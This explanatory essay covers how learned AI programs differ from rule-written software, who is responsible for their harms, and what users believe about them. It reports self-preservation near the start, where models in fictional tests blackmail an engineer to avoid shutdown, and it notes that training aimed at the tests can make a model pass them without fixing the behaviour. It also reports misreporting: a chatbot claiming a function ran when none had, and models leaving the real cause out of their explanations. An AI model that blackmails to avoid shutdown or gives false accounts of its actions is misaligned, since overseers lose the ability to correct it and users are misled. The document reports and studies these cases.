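Researchers have since learned more about which kinds of training work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a failure that Anthropic had found in its own and other companies' models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

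The researchers first tried to correct the misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, each showing the assistant declining to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1%.

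But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. This resembled making a conventional filter pass a test by adding a rule for the test's exact message. Kutasov and colleagues considered this repair risky because developers would lose a way of detecting the problem without having solved much of it.

Another set of examples worked better. In these, the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples matched the best test result, which had otherwise taken about 85 million tokens, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The result depended heavily on how the examples were prepared. When the researchers left out the last step, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

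Training can therefore produce a repair that carries over to situations unlike the examples. But the researchers needed many attempts to find one, and they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also caution that finding no harmful behaviour in their tests wouldn't rule it out in other situations.

Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct repair barely generalized.

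Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) provides the best evidence that training can avoid obvious side effects. The company had Claude work on ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations, one at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. For all ten, it found a fix that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable. But Claude was trying to improve those same scores, and the blackmail experiments show that a model can do much better on a test without improving elsewhere.

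### Who is responsible?

If nobody wrote the behaviour that caused harm, perhaps nobody is responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004).

Matthias started from the idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets that condition. The manufacturer decides what the machine does and tells the operator how to use it. If it doesn't work as described, the manufacturer is responsible, and if the operator misuses it, the operator is. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither chose or could have predicted. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold either responsible, since neither had enough control. Society would have to stop using such machines, which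 he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

The argument is strongest for programs that keep learning during use, such as Graham's proposed spam filter with two delete buttons. After a year, that filter's behaviour would depend on what one user had deleted, and its author would never have seen those messages. The argument is weaker for most language models, because their weights stay fixed during use. A company can therefore test the exact model it is about to release, though not every conversation people will have with it.

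The usual reply is that developers still make the important decisions. They choose the data and the objective, and they decide whether to release the result. The GPT-4o episode supports this. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test that measured it. It knew some testers had doubts but launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and accepted that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its responsibility. Nobody at the company could have predicted the exact reply a particular user would get, but they didn't need to in order to see the risk.

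Statistical testing strengthens the reply. A company whose filter is 98% accurate and sorts 10 million messages a day knows to expect about 200,000 errors a day, even though it can't say which messages they will affect. A restaurant that never checks the temperature of its fridge can't predict which customer will fall ill either, but it is still responsible when one does. If responsibility required predicting each case, no one would be responsible in many situations that have nothing to do with computers.

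The reply is weaker when no reasonable test would have revealed the failure. The law can still make a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless, as it does in many countries for defective products. That compensates the victim, but Matthias also asked whom we can fairly blame, and in such a case the answer may be nobody.

Control is also often divided. The shop in the earlier example can rewrite its chatbot's system prompt or take the chatbot offline, but it can't retrain the model or inspect the training data. It would be unfair to blame the shop for a flaw that only the model's developer could have found. But if customers complain about false delivery dates and the shop does nothing for a month, it is responsible for leaving the chatbot running.

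Knowing that a person wrote the behaviour doesn't settle who is responsible either. People wrote Horizon's rules, yet for years the sub-postmasters took the blame for its faults. In Grok's May episode, someone typed the instruction that caused the trouble, and xAI called the change unauthorised. Whoever typed it bears some responsibility, but xAI decided who could edit the prompt and what checks an edit had to pass before reaching the public.

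## Why the difference does not show from the outside

Users can rarely tell from the screen whether a person wrote a program's behaviour or training produced it. Knowing this would help someone who complains about a mistake, because it affects what the company has to change.

Users see only what they type, what the program returns and the interface around it. Written rules and learned weights can produce the same outputs, so the outputs alone don't show which produced them. Other signs people might go by, such as whether the wording varies, appear with both kinds of program. Asking the program doesn't help much, and neither does the word "AI" in its name. If this is right, a user who knows nothing else about a program can't tell whether its behavior was written as rules or learned from data.

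The claim about outputs is true of small programs, since the written "prize" rule and the learned filter agree on every possible message. It is more debatable for a chatbot that can talk about anything.

### What users can see

A developer can find out where a program's behaviour came from by looking at its source code and training records. Users normally have neither. Some companies publish their models' weights, but these aren't conclusive, because a Tracr network's weights would look much like those of a trained network.

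The interface can hide what a program can do as well as how it was made. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied conversations from a free chat service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The service could only exchange text, so it couldn't open web pages, run code or look up earlier conversations. Other products with a similar chat window could do some of these things. The researchers found 450 conversations about programming in which the user seemed to expect an ability the service lacked, most often reading a web page. The model explicitly refused in only 30.7% of them.

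Refusals were much more common when people asked for pictures or other non-text output (62.9%) than when they asked the model to read a web page (25.3%). This may be partly because a text-only model can't fake a picture but can write a believable summary of a page it never opened. Judging by internet addresses, 18% of the people who asked about web pages did so in more than one conversation, while nobody asked for pictures in more than one. People who saw a request fail may have stopped asking, or stopped using the service.

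One user in the study was playing a game like chess and told the model to call a random function to choose the rook's moves. The model replied that the function had "returned the number 3". Several turns later, the user asked whether it had really run some Python code, and pressed the point. The model then described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples". No function had run. But on a product that can run code, the model could have reported a real random draw in the same words.

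### Signs that mislead

A conventional program needs only a line or two of code to vary its replies, so users cannot reliably tell from changing or repeated wording whether a program has learned to talk or follows a script. If a conventional program builds each reply from a greeting, an apology and a closing phrase, and picks each at random from its own list of ten, it can produce 1,000 different replies.

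Learned programs can also give the same output whenever they get the same input. The spam filter classifies a given message the same way every time until someone retrains it. A language model is normally just as consistent unless the product's decoding policy, which is a written rule, picks tokens partly at random. The variation that makes a chatbot seem so unlike ordinary software therefore depends on that rule, although training determines which words are likely.

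Stock phrases don't reliably show whether a program learned its response or is following a written rule. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China whose official app avoids certain political subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Part of this behaviour comes from training, which made the model itself refuse or give the official line. The rest comes from filters on the company's servers, which can interrupt or overwrite a reply. Someone who sees a refusal in the app can't tell which of these caused it. Researchers could examine the model separately because DeepSeek published the weights. Lin notes that if a company keeps its weights secret, outsiders can't distinguish the trained behaviour from the effects of the filters.

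A bizarre mistake is not enough to show that a program learned from data. In one of the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues read, the model calculated the Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, just above absolute zero, when the conventional answer was about 255. A program written as rules could easily print the same number because of a misplaced bracket.

### Memory that looks like learning

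A chatbot that remembers its user seems to be learning from them, even if its weights never change. Lin explains this by distinguishing three kinds of memory: *parametric memory* in the weights, *contextual memory* in the model's current input, and *external memory* that the product keeps outside the model, such as saved notes.

Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas. On Friday she starts a new conversation, asks again, and the chatbot still leaves out meat:

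| Kind of memory | What it contributes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | The general knowledge that vegetarians don't eat chicken | Until the company changes the model |
| Contextual | Her remark on Monday, for the rest of that conversation | While the remark is still in the input |
| External | A saved note, "the user is vegetarian", which the product adds to the input on Friday | Until someone deletes the note |

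The product has learned something about her in the everyday sense, but only by storing a sentence. If she deletes that sentence and starts another conversation, the chatbot may well suggest chicken. A conventional program can remember people in the same way, as a website does when it greets a returning customer by name.

Lin warns against two opposite mistakes about what a chatbot retains. One is to see it as an ever-growing diary that learns from every conversation. People who believe this might correct an error and expect the chatbot to get it right for everyone from then on. The other is to think that the chatbot retains nothing. People might then type in something confidential, although the product may keep a log of it. Lin thinks many of the privacy risks come from external memory.

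The chatbot's replies can encourage either mistake. In the logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied, one user said their laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics. The model's reply offered to continue that conversation, though the model had no access to it. Five other users tried to erase the current conversation, usually by typing only "clear". The service had no such command, but none of the replies mentioned this. One user got the reply "Understood!", and the earlier messages stayed in the conversation.

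### Asking the program

Asking a program how it works is not a reliable way to tell which kind it is, because a conventional program can print any sentence its author typed, including "I am a neural network". When a chatbot replies that it is a language model trained on text, that is usually true, but it may be repeating a description from its training data or system prompt. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) separates two things we might want from such a statement. It should match what the program does, and it should arise from the process it describes. A statement can be true without arising from that process.

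Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths at once to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. The company also acknowledges that some of what its method shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

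Later research suggests that other models may add differently. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026), researchers could read the last digit of each number inside a small model trained further on arithmetic, but they found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Dalton used simple tests to detect the carried digit in the internal activity of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. But when Dalton altered that activity to change a carry from 0 to 1, or the reverse, the answer seldom changed as it should have. One method produced the expected answer in 12.5% of 64 cases with the finished model, and another never did. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model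 uses everything researchers can find in it.

Dalton also studied sums for which the model wrote out its working before answering. This working can affect the answer because it becomes part of the input for the words that follow. The finished model and two versions from earlier in its training all answered more accurately when given the finished model's working than when given working from either earlier version. However, an explanation that a user asks for afterwards can't have helped to produce the answer.

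A model's explanation of its own answer can leave out a cause that researchers know was there. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models mentioned the expert's influence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh points out that leaving out a cause doesn't prove that the model had no access to it, since the cause might affect the explanation without appearing in it.

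A model's explanations of its own answers can still help an observer predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model then predicts its verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations have closed a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction. Across the 18 models tested, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even when those models were stronger.

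But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the vehicle continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

Researchers disagree about how far models can report on their own processing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. That seems too strong given Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report on. Researchers asked Claude to choose a sport silently, found the pattern for soccer, and replaced it with the one for rugby. Claude then reported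 that it had been thinking of rugby, so its report depended on the pattern. However, these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Claude is less able to report on the rest.

Even an accurate description of a program's method wouldn't reveal where the method came from. A programmer could write a conventional program that adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. If Claude really had carried the 1, it would still have learned to do so from examples.

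### What the label covers

The word "AI" on a product doesn't show whether the program learned from data or follows written rules. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it for a proposal to fund a 1956 summer project, and Bender considers it a marketing term even then, because McCarthy and his co-authors needed one name for a diverse collection of problems. Researchers have tried both written rules and statistical methods on the same tasks, including translation and image processing. Statistical methods have become more popular over time, so a product sold as AI today probably has a learned part, but the label doesn't identify that part or show whether it caused the output a user is asking about.

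Explanations in the press can be confusing too. Popular Science's *The logic behind AI chatbots like ChatGPT is surprisingly basic* introduces language models as a kind of algorithm trained on fill-in-the-blank exercises, then says that, put more simply, they are "human-written instructions that tell computers how to solve a problem". On its own, that description fits a conventional program. In context it seems to explain the word "algorithm", and the article later says that researchers "don't have to rigidly define any rules or grammar" for the model. It also quotes a researcher who compares a chatbot to an algorithm with little knobs that learn from data.

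The article is right about learning overall, but a reader who stops after the first paragraph will get the wrong idea. People did write the instructions for training and running the model, but those instructions don't include how to answer a question about cats. Another sentence could mislead readers about when the learning happens. According to the article, the algorithm "scours texts written by humans" to complete "The cat sat on the ___". That sounds like a search done while the user waits, but the model normally relies on weights set long before, during training.

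### ELIZA

People can also make the opposite mistake and see far more in a set of written rules than is there. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program looked for keywords in what the user typed. Each keyword triggered rules that took the sentence apart, and further rules put some of the pieces back together as a reply.

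Invention and Technology's *Joe and Eliza* recounts a conversation in which a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come. ELIZA replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here". It could do this by swapping "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", without any information about boyfriends. She added that he said she was depressed, and ELIZA was sorry to hear it. A simplified rule for that reply might look like this:

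```
if the message contains "I'm" followed by "depressed", "sad" or "unhappy":
    reply "I am sorry to hear you are" and add that word
```

IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that some people wanted to be left alone with the program so they could confide in it. They were treating it as something that could understand them. Much of the conversation's meaning came from the users, who knew what it is like to be depressed and interpreted its replies in light of that.

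Weizenbaum wanted to make ELIZA seem less magical by explaining its rules. Once someone has explained a program plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". This works for ELIZA because each rule is easy to follow and together they account for everything it does. An equally clear explanation of how engineers train a language model doesn't have quite the same effect, because nobody who has read it could write the model's weights themselves.

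### Could anyone have written this by hand?

ELIZA's replies could be convincing for a few sentences. A modern chatbot can explain a tax form, turn the explanation into a limerick and then critique the limerick. Surely nobody could have written rules for all that. If so, fluent conversation on any subject is evidence of training that users can see.

The philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Each time the user replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with everything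 typed so far.

This machine could chat sensibly about anything for an hour, and it wouldn't always give the same answers. It would still be a conventional program, because people wrote every reply and the conditions for using it. Block used the example to argue against the idea that anything able to converse sensibly must be intelligent. He thought his machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and he compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other. The example is an equally good argument against the idea that sensible conversation proves a program was trained.

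But nobody could build it. Block supposed that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than there are particles in the universe. Even very short conversations would take too long to cover. If all eight billion people on Earth wrote one reply per second, they could answer every possible opening sentence in about 35 hours. Answering every possible second remark as well would take them about four trillion years.

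Block considered ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting its vocabulary or combining a smaller list with tricks like ELIZA's, but he accepted that these would only postpone the explosion in numbers. His argument didn't need a machine that could be built, because a logically possible one is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. The explosion matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what kind of program is on their screen, because that program must be one that can be built.

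The objection is therefore right about long, open-ended conversations. Written rules could in principle produce the same outputs, but an expert can still be nearly certain that they didn't. For example, an expert might ask a shop's chatbot for a limerick in Welsh about a late parcel. If it writes a good one, it almost certainly uses a language model. If it replies "Sorry, I can only help with orders", the expert has learned little, because that reply could come from a hand-written program, a filter or a language model following its system prompt. Even after a good limerick, the expert would not know whether the order search is ordinary code.

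The limerick is strong evidence to an expert because of background knowledge that doesn't appear on the screen. The expert knows how quickly the number of possible conversations grows, that programmers writing rules by hand never came close to covering them, and that a program can learn from data instead. Someone without that background could see the same limerick and reasonably suppose that a large company had employed enough clever people to write the rules.

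## What users believe

Many Americans do suppose that people wrote the rules. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how AI learns to write and what it does when it answers a question. They made the data public, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) gives the results:

| Question | Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
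| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when it answers? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

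The most accurate answers are that AI read a lot of text and that it guesses the next words. On the second question, 28% of people chose the right answer. Random picks from the four answers would have been right 25% of the time, and the survey's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the result is hardly better than chance. But people weren't picking at random, since more than seven times as many chose the database as the hidden writer.

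Since 39% of adults answered the first question correctly and only 28% the second, at least 11% got the first right and the second wrong. They may imagine that AI read a huge library, kept it and now looks things up in it. If so, they know that the program learned from data but are wrong about what training produced.

A fixed list of answers can also make people seem to have a theory when they have none. Of the adults surveyed, 42% had never used a chatbot, yet the shares for the second question add up to 100% without an "I don't know" answer. When researchers let people answer in their own words, many turn out to have no definite idea.

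### Written rules

Older adults tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules. The youngest adults, college graduates and frequent users of AI were more likely to choose the one about reading.

Altogether, 56% chose one of the two answers in which people manually gave the chatbot its ability to write. Both answers have some basis, since companies do use sample answers in training and write rules into system prompts. But the chatbot doesn't store the sample answers to repeat later, and a model couldn't use the rules unless it could already write.

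Some people who have just used a product hold similar beliefs. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study of an AI assistant that searches for information and uses a language model to choose what to do. Users commonly expected the assistant to make those choices by following rigid rules, such as a decision tree or a database lookup.

Children are a useful comparison because many have encountered AI only recently. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) studied children's *mental models* of AI, the pictures of how a system works that people use to explain and predict what it does. The researchers gave children puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Afterwards, the children wrote down whether they thought AI could solve the puzzles, and how.

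After a trial session with eight children, the researchers ran the activity with 106 children in grades 3 to 8, most of them between 8 and 14 years old, at a university science event. They sorted the answers into three groups:

| Mental model | What the child thinks AI does | Children | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Finds patterns in data | 38 | "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn" |
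| Deductive | Applies rules or knowledge it already has | 34 | "they are coded to be able to" |
| Inherent | Solves puzzles because it is AI | 34 | "Because they are robots" |

The deductive group comes closest to believing that AI follows written rules. One fourth-grader wrote, "If the people who program it can, AI can do it too". That is roughly how an expert system works, but it doesn't reliably predict what a program that learns can do, as Samuel found when his checkers program beat him.

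Fewer than 34 of the children clearly believed that AI follows written rules, though, because the deductive group also included some who thought AI would find similar puzzles online and others who thought the user would have to tell it how to solve them. The word "programmed" is also ambiguous. A seventh-grader who wrote that "AI is programmed to recognize patterns in data" went into the inductive group. A child who writes only that AI is programmed could mean the same thing, or that someone typed in the solutions.

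People who ask chatbots for help with code sometimes treat them as conventional programs. O'Brien and colleagues used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then checked the 754 most promising by hand. In 85 conversations the user treated the model as a calculator, and in 84 the user expected it to run code. One user asked it to "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27". A mathematics program gets the answer, 13.5, by following a method that someone wrote. The model behind this chatbot could only produce likely text, which might also contain the correct answer.

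The researchers counted such requests whether or not the answer was right, because they were studying what users seemed to think the program was. But a request is weak evidence of a belief. Some users may have been trying things out, and the researchers had to drop several categories because they couldn't agree on what people's words implied. For example, someone who asks whether their code "works" may want the model to run it or only to read it. The logs are even weaker evidence of where users think the model's abilities came from.

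### Stored answers

The most popular answer in the Searchlight survey was that AI looks things up in a database. This answer is also the hardest to mark as wrong, because many chatbots can search the web, and the shop's chatbot does look up order 4417 in a database. The survey had no option for a program that searches and then writes an answer from what it finds, so someone who had watched a chatbot do that might well have chosen the database answer.

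In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), participants most commonly thought of Microsoft's Copilot as a search engine that looked up their question and summarised the results. This is close to the truth, because Copilot bases its answers on results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It also displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before it replies. However, the participants' picture leaves out the language model that writes the summary.

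In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often assumed that the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. This may happen if the product includes a search tool. The assumption is less accurate when the chatbot answers without searching, because there may be no page that contains the answer.

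When a product searches the web, the model still writes the answer. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which presents a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, includes a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". The card explains that the model can't look anything up by itself, and that when a product searches the web for it, the model's answer may still differ from what the search found. A link under an answer is therefore good evidence that the product searched, but the user has to open the page to find out whether it supports the answer.

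A better survey question would specify that the chatbot can't look anything up. A quiz in *PatchLens* (2026) does this by asking about a chatbot "that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools". In one question, such a chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist. The right answer is that it predicted likely text, as it does when it says something true. One wrong answer is that it retrieved the wrong entry from its stored facts. If the Searchlight survey had worded its question this way, fewer people might have chosen the database answer, and those who did would have been more clearly mistaken.

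Saying that a model has "stored" a fact isn't entirely wrong. A model that can name the capital of Texas without searching must have something in its weights that makes "Austin" likely. But unlike a database, the weights have no entry for Texas that somebody could find and correct.

The belief in stored answers is older than ChatGPT. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Mertala and Fagerlund, 2023) reports a survey of 195 pupils aged 12 and 13 from ten school classes, carried out in April and May 2021. The pupils answered five open questions, including what AI means and how it works. The researchers avoided questions such as how one could teach a computer, which would have shown the pupils that computers can learn.

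Twelve pupils described AI as a machine with knowledge or intelligence that people had installed in advance. One wrote, "AI is not learnt knowledge". Another thought AI was a device that, like a computer, "doesn't think but knows things". Mertala and Fagerlund suggest that the Finnish language may encourage this idea, because the word for computer, *tietokone*, literally means "knowledge machine".

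They classify the belief as a misconception because many AI systems improve when they get new data. That seems a little harsh, since the pupils were writing about AI in general, and an expert system does contain knowledge that people put there. Even for a chatbot, the pupils would have been right that its abilities are in place before anyone uses it, but wrong about how those abilities got there.

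The twelve pupils made up 6% of the class sample. That figure isn't comparable with the 45% of American adults who chose the database, because the pupils had to come up with the idea themselves, while the adults were shown it and were surveyed four years later. In the Finnish survey, 32 pupils answered "I don't know" or something similar both when asked what AI means and when asked how it works.

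Programming conversations give a third kind of evidence. In 221 of the 450 conversations that O'Brien and colleagues singled out, the user seemed to expect the model to read a web page or another online source. These users may have known that the model had learned from data and been wrong only about what this service could do.

### Innate intelligence

About a third of the children in the puzzle study didn't mention rules, data or any other source of AI's abilities. They thought AI could solve the puzzles because it was smart or fast, or because they had seen it do hard things such as "tenth-grade calculus". One child reasoned that AI had probably made the puzzles, so it would know the answers.

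These children had not really chosen between written rules and learning, since either kind of program can be good at puzzles. If the researchers had asked them how AI became so smart, some might have said that people coded it and others that it had practised.

The most common misconception among the Finnish pupils was that AI resembles a person. Mertala and Fagerlund found it in 35 pupils' answers, for example that robots can think or that AI can have its own emotions and personality. Some pupils mentioned films, and others mentioned voice assistants such as Siri, whose replies sometimes include jokes about having feelings. Younger children can have similar ideas. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) used questionnaires and interviews to study Scottish children aged 6 to 11. Most of them overestimated the intelligence of voice assistants and were unsure whether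 the assistants had feelings or could act on their own.

Another ten Finnish pupils didn't connect AI with machines. One thought it meant thinking about what you could do before doing it, and others thought it meant making quick decisions or pretending to know something. The language may be to blame here too, because the Finnish for AI is *tekoäly*, and *teko* can mean "artificial" but also "an act". These pupils may have been working out the meaning of an unfamiliar word, so counting their answers as theories about AI would be a mistake. Only 18% of all the pupils thought they knew the subject well, and the researchers expect most of the misconceptions to be fairly easy to correct.

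The Searchlight survey didn't offer innate intelligence as an answer, so it's unclear how many adults think of AI this way. But some adults do see intention in a chatbot's mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when a chatbot writes nonsense. People with a background in computer science, or a lot of experience with language models, treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, which they found uncanny and frightening.

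### Learning from data

The correct belief becomes more common as children get older. In the puzzle study, the share of children with an inherent model fell with each grade, and nobody beyond grade 6 had one. The share with an inductive model rose, and by grade 7 it was the most common model. Grade and mental model were moderately strongly related (Cramér's V = 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the relationship was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001).

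The figures for the oldest children are less reliable, though, because only 13 seventh-graders and 8 eighth-graders took part. All the children had come to a science event in one part of the United States, so they probably knew more about AI than most children their age. Since the researchers tested each child only once, the difference between grades could reflect what the older children had learned at school as much as their development.

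Children in the inductive group often understood the general idea but got some details wrong. In the trial session, a ten-year-old thought that AI would learn from the answers he and the others gave to the puzzles. It would do so only if someone collected the answers and used them for training. Another child wrote that AI "gets better over time", which is true of Graham's spam filter with two delete buttons but not of most language models.

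Dangol and colleagues point out that the latest models also learn to reason by attempting hard problems and getting rewards for success, so neither examples of puzzles nor written rules fully explain them. An eighth-grader who wrote that AI can learn "by trying over and over again" described this kind of training rather well.

Adults who choose the right answer in a survey may have equally mixed ideas. The 39% who said that AI read huge amounts of text include people who could explain how a model predicts words and people who had only heard that AI companies use a lot of books. Since only 28% then chose prediction, many of the 39% probably couldn't have said what the reading was for.

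### Does using AI correct the picture?

Using a chatbot, even regularly, doesn't show people how it answers. Frequent users did better than other people on the first Searchlight question, perhaps because they had read more about how AI learns. But on the second, only 27% of regular users chose prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same shares as among all adults.

A newer survey found a similar pattern. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the answers of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026:

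| | Say they understand the basics of how AI works | Average score on 12 true-or-false statements about AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 59% | 48% |
| Daily users | 82% | 49% |

Someone who guessed every time would score 50% on average, so neither group did well. However, a "don't know" option would bring the scores down if respondents had one. The average combines all 12 statements, so it doesn't show how many people believe AI relies on written rules or a database. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concludes that use seems to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The survey compares different people at one time, so it's also possible that confident people are more likely to use AI every day.

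Dangol and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a child's mental model and the kinds of AI the child had used. The associations with chatbots (p = .076) and with AI in video games (p = .071) were close to the usual threshold of .05, so a larger study might find a link.

Long before chatbots became popular, researchers had seen users' beliefs about a system persist despite experience with it. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) describes a learned program that estimated whether a manager was free to talk. For three months, it prompted four managers in a university's human resources department to report once an hour how interruptible they were. It then fitted a statistical model for each manager, using signals such as typing and sound. A screen outside each office showed the estimate as a colour between red and green.

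Eight people who worked for these managers used the screens for six weeks, and the researchers interviewed them repeatedly. None of them knew anything about programming or machine learning. Before the screens arrived, they had decided whether to knock mainly by listening for talking and checking whether the door was open, which the system couldn't sense.

By the end, the employees had given up some of their early mistakes about what the system sensed. But their overall picture of how it reached its estimates hardly changed, even when that picture was wrong and they had seen evidence against it. One group's screens also displayed up to three of the signals behind each estimate, such as "talking detected", but Tullio and colleagues doubt that such simple feedback is enough to speed up users' learning. Several employees described the system in ways that resembled simple machine learning, so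 some people without training could grasp the idea. With only eight people, the study can show that a wrong picture may last through six weeks of daily work, but not how often that happens.

### Do users need to know?

Many people drive without knowing how an engine works, and chatbots may be no different. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes a *functional* mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a *structural* one, which covers how and why it works. On one view, users need only the functional kind. Someone who knows that a chatbot can't open links and sometimes invents references can use it sensibly without having heard of weights.

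O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products describe their abilities to users somewhere other than the conversation, because the model's own replies on the subject are unreliable. A notice beside the text box saying "This chatbot cannot open web pages" could have helped in 221 of their 450 conversations, and it wouldn't need to mention training.

Developers can also change a product to suit what people already believe. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) found that users' mental models affected how they dealt with a dialogue system. Users rated a system that adapted to those models as more usable than versions that didn't, and more of its conversations succeeded. Similarly, when companies added web search to their chatbots, the belief that chatbots look things up became more accurate without users having to learn anything.

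The main argument against stopping at functional knowledge is that it runs out when something unexpected happens. As Kulesza and colleagues put it, knowing how to use a computer doesn't mean you can fix one that won't turn on. Suppose a chatbot that isn't searching the web cites a court case that doesn't exist. Each belief suggests a different explanation and a different response:

| Belief | Likely explanation of the false citation | What the user might do |
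|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A programmer made a mistake | Report the bug and wait for someone to fix it |
| Stored answers | One entry in the database is wrong | Ask for a correction and go on trusting the other entries |
| Innate intelligence | The AI lied or didn't care | Argue with it, or become afraid of it |
| Learning from data | The model produced likely text, as it always does | Check every other case it cited |

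The second row is the most worrying. One wrong entry in a well-kept database is little reason to doubt the rest, so a lawyer who thought the citations came from such a database could reasonably replace the false citation and file the document. But if the model produced all the citations by prediction, the others may be false for the same reason.

In one of the programming conversations, a user tried the wrong fix. The user had asked for a program to analyse some weather data and linked to the file. The model couldn't open the link, so it guessed that the data had columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour". The file actually had a single column for the date and time. When the program failed, the user pasted in the error, and the model told the user to make sure those columns existed. Someone who thinks the model has read the file will look for a fault in the data, while someone who knows it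 was guessing will paste in the real column names. But the notice about web pages would have helped this user just as much as a lesson on machine learning.

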